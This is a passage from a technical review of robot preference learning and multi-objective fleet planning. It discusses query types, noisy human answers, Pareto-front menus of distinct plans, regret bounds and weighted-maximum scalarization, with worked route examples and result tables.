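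Neither drink study used maximum regret queries. Wilde tested them on simulated users in the thesis, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) reports only random and information gain queries for the people in the drink studies. The finding that maximum regret queries are easier to answer therefore rests on simulated users, for whom a query's difficulty depends only on how close the two paths are in cost. A person may also struggle when two paths differ in many ways at once, as paths that are optimal for very different users often do.

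### How people answer in practice

Other recent studies confirm that people don't behave as the usual models assume, though this doesn't always ruin the result. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated simulated robot movements and often gave different ratings to movements with similar true rewards, which a simulated rater would not do. The robot still learned almost as well from their ratings as from simulated ones.

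Noise that averages out is less of a problem than a preference that the reward function leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared movements while seeing each movement's score under the assumed reward. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the movement with the lower score because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A robot whose reward function has no feature for clumsiness could not learn this preference from more answers.

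People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers from a language model on a five-point scale and later repeated 75 of the comparisons. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers left the slight preferences out of their model tests. This favors graded answers, because a change from slightly preferring A to slightly preferring B is a contradiction if the robot records only choices, but a small movement across the middle of Wilde's slider.

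The distances on a scale are harder to interpret. Wilde's model assumes that moving a slider halfway to the end indicates half as large a difference as moving it all the way. Language model developers also collect graded preferences, and in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual practice of adding the grades to a model of plain choices through ad hoc adjustments. They propose ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories, which does not require "much better" to be a fixed multiple of "slightly better."

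Learning can also take a lot of data when a user's personal scale is unknown. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) proves that when a user's thresholds between grades are unknown, learning a fine ranking takes more ratings than comparisons, even if the user makes no mistakes. The result is about ratings of single items, so it does not apply directly to a slider between two paths. But the saturation point is a similar unknown, and Wilde's robot has to learn both it and the weights from the same few answers.

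*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids asking people how strong their preferences are, because answering takes extra effort and people are not always good at judging this. It infers strength from signs such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are generally faster than others, so the method only compares response times within a group, such as one person's answers. In tests on artificial data, it needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as a standard model to predict choices equally well. The method would let an operator keep the soft choices that people in the drink studies found easier, but its tests used simulated response times.

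## Offering an operator distinct trade-offs for a robot fleet

The methods described so far infer an operator's weights from their answers to questions. At TU Delft, Wilde took a different approach, in which the software computes a small set of good but clearly different plans and the operator picks one. *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) applies this approach to a fleet of robots that picks up and delivers items in a building.

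In their introductory example, two robots have two packages to deliver, and the quick route crosses a crowded lobby. If only waiting time counts, the robots drive through the lobby freely. If they avoid it whenever they can, the waits become very long and packages may miss their deadlines. A plan in between crosses the lobby once and still delivers on time.

### A menu instead of a set of weights

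In the corridor example, route P takes 10 minutes and avoids the corridor, Q takes 6 minutes and travels 4 meters in it, and R takes 7.5 minutes and travels 1.8 meters in it. All three are Pareto-optimal because no other route improves on any of them in one respect without being worse in the other. The set of all Pareto-optimal solutions is the Pareto front. Planning software usually needs a single number to minimize, so engineers combine the objectives into one, a step called scalarization. The most common form is a weighted sum, and if the weights are positive, the solution that minimizes it is always on the Pareto front.

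Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that learning a user's linear reward function amounts to finding the point on the Pareto front that the user likes best. Queries find this point by elimination, while a menu shows the user a sample of the front to choose from.

A menu shows operators how much time robots lose by staying out of an area, which operators could not see when they drew their rules. It doesn't require a model of how people answer questions or make mistakes. Several people can also discuss the same menu, which matters because, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora note, the right trade-off often depends on the people in the building as well as the operator.

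But a menu only works for a few objectives. The algorithm starts by computing a plan for each objective while ignoring the others, so an operator with 20 rules would get 21 extreme plans, one for each rule and one for time, before the first compromise. The fleet study avoids this by treating all the areas where robots are unwelcome as one objective. It uses at most three objectives: delivery time, traffic through those areas and total distance.

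### Why evenly spaced weights waste effort

A plan for a fleet is a policy, a procedure for deciding which robot takes which delivery and by what route as new requests arrive. Computing the best assignment is usually too hard, so the planner uses heuristics, but one simulated run with two objectives still takes about 3.9 seconds. Trying 10 sets of weights on 20 runs each takes 13 minutes, and for a city-wide ride-sharing service a single run can take up to a day. The software therefore can't generate thousands of plans and select the best few.

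Spacing the weights evenly can produce near-duplicates and leave gaps elsewhere. In the corridor example, if v is the weight on meters and 1 − v is the weight on minutes, four evenly spaced values of v (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) give Q, Q, P and P. Two of the four results are duplicates, and R, the operator's favorite, is missing.

Requests also arrive at random, so each plan has a distribution of costs that vary from day to day, which can be plotted as a cloud of points. If two plans' clouds mostly overlap, the operator gains little from being offered both, even if their average costs differ.

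### Splitting the widest gap

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random sequences of delivery requests.
2. For each objective, run the planner on all 20 sequences as if nothing else mattered.
3. Find the two neighboring sets of weights whose plans differ most in average cost, and try the weights halfway between them.
4. Run the planner with the new weights on the same 20 sequences.
5. Add the new plan to the menu only if its costs are statistically different from those of every plan already on it.
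6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget of weights to try runs out.

In the corridor example, the algorithm would start with Q and P, try v = 0.5 and find R. For two objectives in general, Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate the search with this sequence, where a single number again stands for the weights:

| Weight tried | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Each considers only one objective | Keep both |
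| 0.5 | Midpoint of the only gap | Keep |
| 0.25 | The plans for 0 and 0.5 differ more than those for 0.5 and 1 | Reject, because its costs overlap with those of 0 |
| 0.375 | Midpoint between 0.25 and 0.5 | Keep |

After rejecting the weight 0.25, the algorithm no longer searches between 0 and 0.25, where the plans are too similar, but it still uses 0.25 as an endpoint for the next split.

The test in step 5 estimates the chance of mistaking one plan's costs for another's as e^(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In the simulations, this chance had to be at most 0.1. Each time a midpoint reproduces the plan at one end of its gap, the algorithm halves that gap's priority so that it doesn't keep searching a wide gap with no other plans inside.

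Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that the general problem is NP-hard even for one robot with one delivery. The robot would just need the shortest path if it had a single objective such as distance, but with several objectives and a large enough budget, the menu would have to contain every Pareto-optimal path. One could then use the menu to determine whether any path stays below a given limit on every objective, which is already NP-hard.

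They also proved that the algorithm is complete, meaning that with a large enough finite budget it finds every solution that is optimal for some weights. The theorem assumes that each solution is optimal for a range of weights, however small, because a search by midpoints could forever miss a solution that is optimal only at one exact value. They also switched off the test for distinct plans in the proof, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good short menu. The theorem applies to optimal solutions, but the simulations used a heuristic planner.

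### How good the menus were

The simulations used a real office floor plan and an artificial map with a central lobby. Between 2 and 8 robots, each able to carry four items at once, made 100 or 200 deliveries. The researchers tested the menus on 20 new request sequences. They compared the algorithm with evenly spaced weights and with a divide-and-conquer method from chemical engineering, which also rejects similar solutions but doesn't look for the widest gap first.

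In one example with 4 robots, 100 deliveries, two objectives and a budget of 10 weights, the results were:

| Method | Plans on the menu | Largest gap | Average chance of confusing two plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the widest gap | 9 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Evenly spaced weights | 9 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Divide and conquer | 7 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

The gaps are measured on a scale where each average cost runs from 0 to 1. In an example with three objectives, the new method's largest gap was 0.24, again smaller than the largest gaps for evenly spaced weights (0.32) and divide and conquer (0.37). Its chance of confusion was below 0.01.

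Evenly spaced weights did better against the new method when they could use the whole budget. With two objectives and budgets of 10 or 15, they left smaller gaps than the new method, although many of the plans were near-duplicates. Both methods had tried the same number of weights, so an engineer could have deleted the duplicates afterward, but the study did not test this. With three objectives and larger budgets, the new method left smaller gaps than even the full set of evenly spaced weights, so the case for using it is stronger under those conditions.

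The test for distinct plans also needs enough data. In one setting with two robots and two objectives, the average chance of confusion on new sequences was 0.00 when the algorithm built the menu from 20 sequences, but 0.14 when it used only 10.

No operator chose from any of these menus. A person might not notice or care about the difference between two plans, even if their costs are statistically distinct. It is also unclear whether people can choose well among nine plans when each has several average costs that vary from day to day. Wilde and Alonso-Mora leave this to future work and suggest showing the plans in pairs, as in Wilde's earlier studies. They also want to study how people choose between plans with similar cost distributions.

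### Limiting how much a user can lose

A gap in average costs only indirectly measures what a user loses when the ideal plan is missing. In *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022), Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, including Wilde, measure this loss as regret, here the difference in cost between the best plan offered and the best possible plan. They look for a small set of weights that keeps regret low for every possible user.

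The software would need the best plan for every user to compute this regret exactly, but it can calculate an upper bound without them. Suppose the menu in the corridor example contains only Q and P. A user with v = 0.5 has a cost of 5 with either route. The lowest possible cost is 6 at v = 0, where only minutes count, and 0 at v = 1, where only meters count. With weighted sums, the lowest cost between these two points can't fall below the straight line connecting them, which is at 3 when v = 0.5. The regret there is therefore at most 5 − 3 = 2. This bound is higher than at any other v, so the algorithm runs the planner at v = 0.5 and finds R, with a cost of 4.65. The true regret was only 0.35, and adding R to the menu lowers the bound for all users to about 0.3.

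In simulations of a car-like vehicle with three objectives, three sets of weights chosen this way, plus the single-objective ones, had a median error of 8%, compared with 16% for ten evenly spaced sets. However, the method needs a planner that always finds the best solution, which rules it out for most fleets. In *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction by storing every solution found so far and using the best of them for each set of weights. They warn that evenly spaced weights can still be more robust when the planner is unreliable.

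These sets can also supply the paths for preference queries. Botros and colleagues had simulated users answer ten queries each, with paths from either their method or randomly sampled weights. The robot found a nearly optimal path with their method, but learning sometimes stalled with the random weights because the set contained no path close to the user's best one. The simulated users made no mistakes, though, and Botros and colleagues say the method still needs studies with people.

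### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

All these methods use weighted sums, so they can only offer plans that are optimal for some choice of weights. They miss compromises like route S, which takes 9 minutes and travels 1 meter in the corridor. Route S is Pareto-optimal, but no value of w makes it the best route.

Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, replace the sum with a maximum. The cost of a path is then its largest weighted objective, plus a tiny share of all the objectives to break ties. If a minute counts 1 and a meter counts 6, S becomes the best route:

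| Route | Minutes | Meters × 6 | Weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| R | 7.5 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| S | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The weighted maximum can reach every Pareto-optimal solution with the right weights. A weighted sum misses solutions in the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, where a weighted average of two other solutions' scores is better than the score of the compromise between them. Such parts are common in robotics because a robot often has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other.

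This affects the preference studies in two ways. If the robot shows only paths that are optimal for some weights, a person who would like S best never sees it and has to choose between P and R. The robot finds weights that fit the answers, and nobody notices that a better route was available. If the robot does show S, the person prefers it to both P and R, and no single w fits both answers. The robot would then treat a consistent preference as a contradiction or a mistake. This may explain some of the four participants in the traffic rules study whose answers fitted no weights, but we can't tell from the study. Simulated users with linear costs can't reveal the problem because they never like S best.

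To measure how many trade-offs the weighted sum misses, Wilde and colleagues tried 200 random sets of weights with each method. On a map with two objectives, path length and total closeness to obstacles, the weighted sum found 11 distinct solutions and the weighted maximum found 40. On the simple driving task from the tests of maximum regret, the weighted sum found 22 and the weighted maximum found 29. The weighted sum therefore misses trade-offs even on this standard test for preference learning, although the difference is much smaller.

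Planning with a weighted maximum is harder. On a map of discrete points and connections, minimizing a weighted maximum is NP-hard, while Dijkstra's algorithm quickly minimizes a weighted sum. Wilde and colleagues' approximate planner came within 0.1% of the optimal value on a map with 2,000 points, but took about 250 times as long as Dijkstra's algorithm (still under 3 seconds). Using an estimate of the remaining distance reduced this to less than 35 times as long. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues have since made such planning 10 to 100 times faster. They also proved that, if the sum and the maximum use the same weights for n objectives, the path with the lowest weighted sum has a weighted maximum at most n times the lowest possible. In the example above, the weighted sum picks P, whose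 weighted maximum is 10. The lowest possible is 9, so the limit is 18. Existing fleet planners can't minimize a weighted maximum, so the menus for fleets still leave out compromises like S.

Wilde and colleagues suggest using the weighted maximum to learn preferences but haven't yet tried it. Each answer would be harder to use, because it would no longer make a single flat cut through the space of possible weights. People also probably don't judge paths this way. With the weights above, a 9-minute route with 1.5 meters in the corridor has a cost of 9, while a 9.1-minute route that avoids the corridor has a cost of 9.1. The robot would go through the corridor to save six seconds, which an operator who wants to keep robots out of the corridor would be unlikely to accept.
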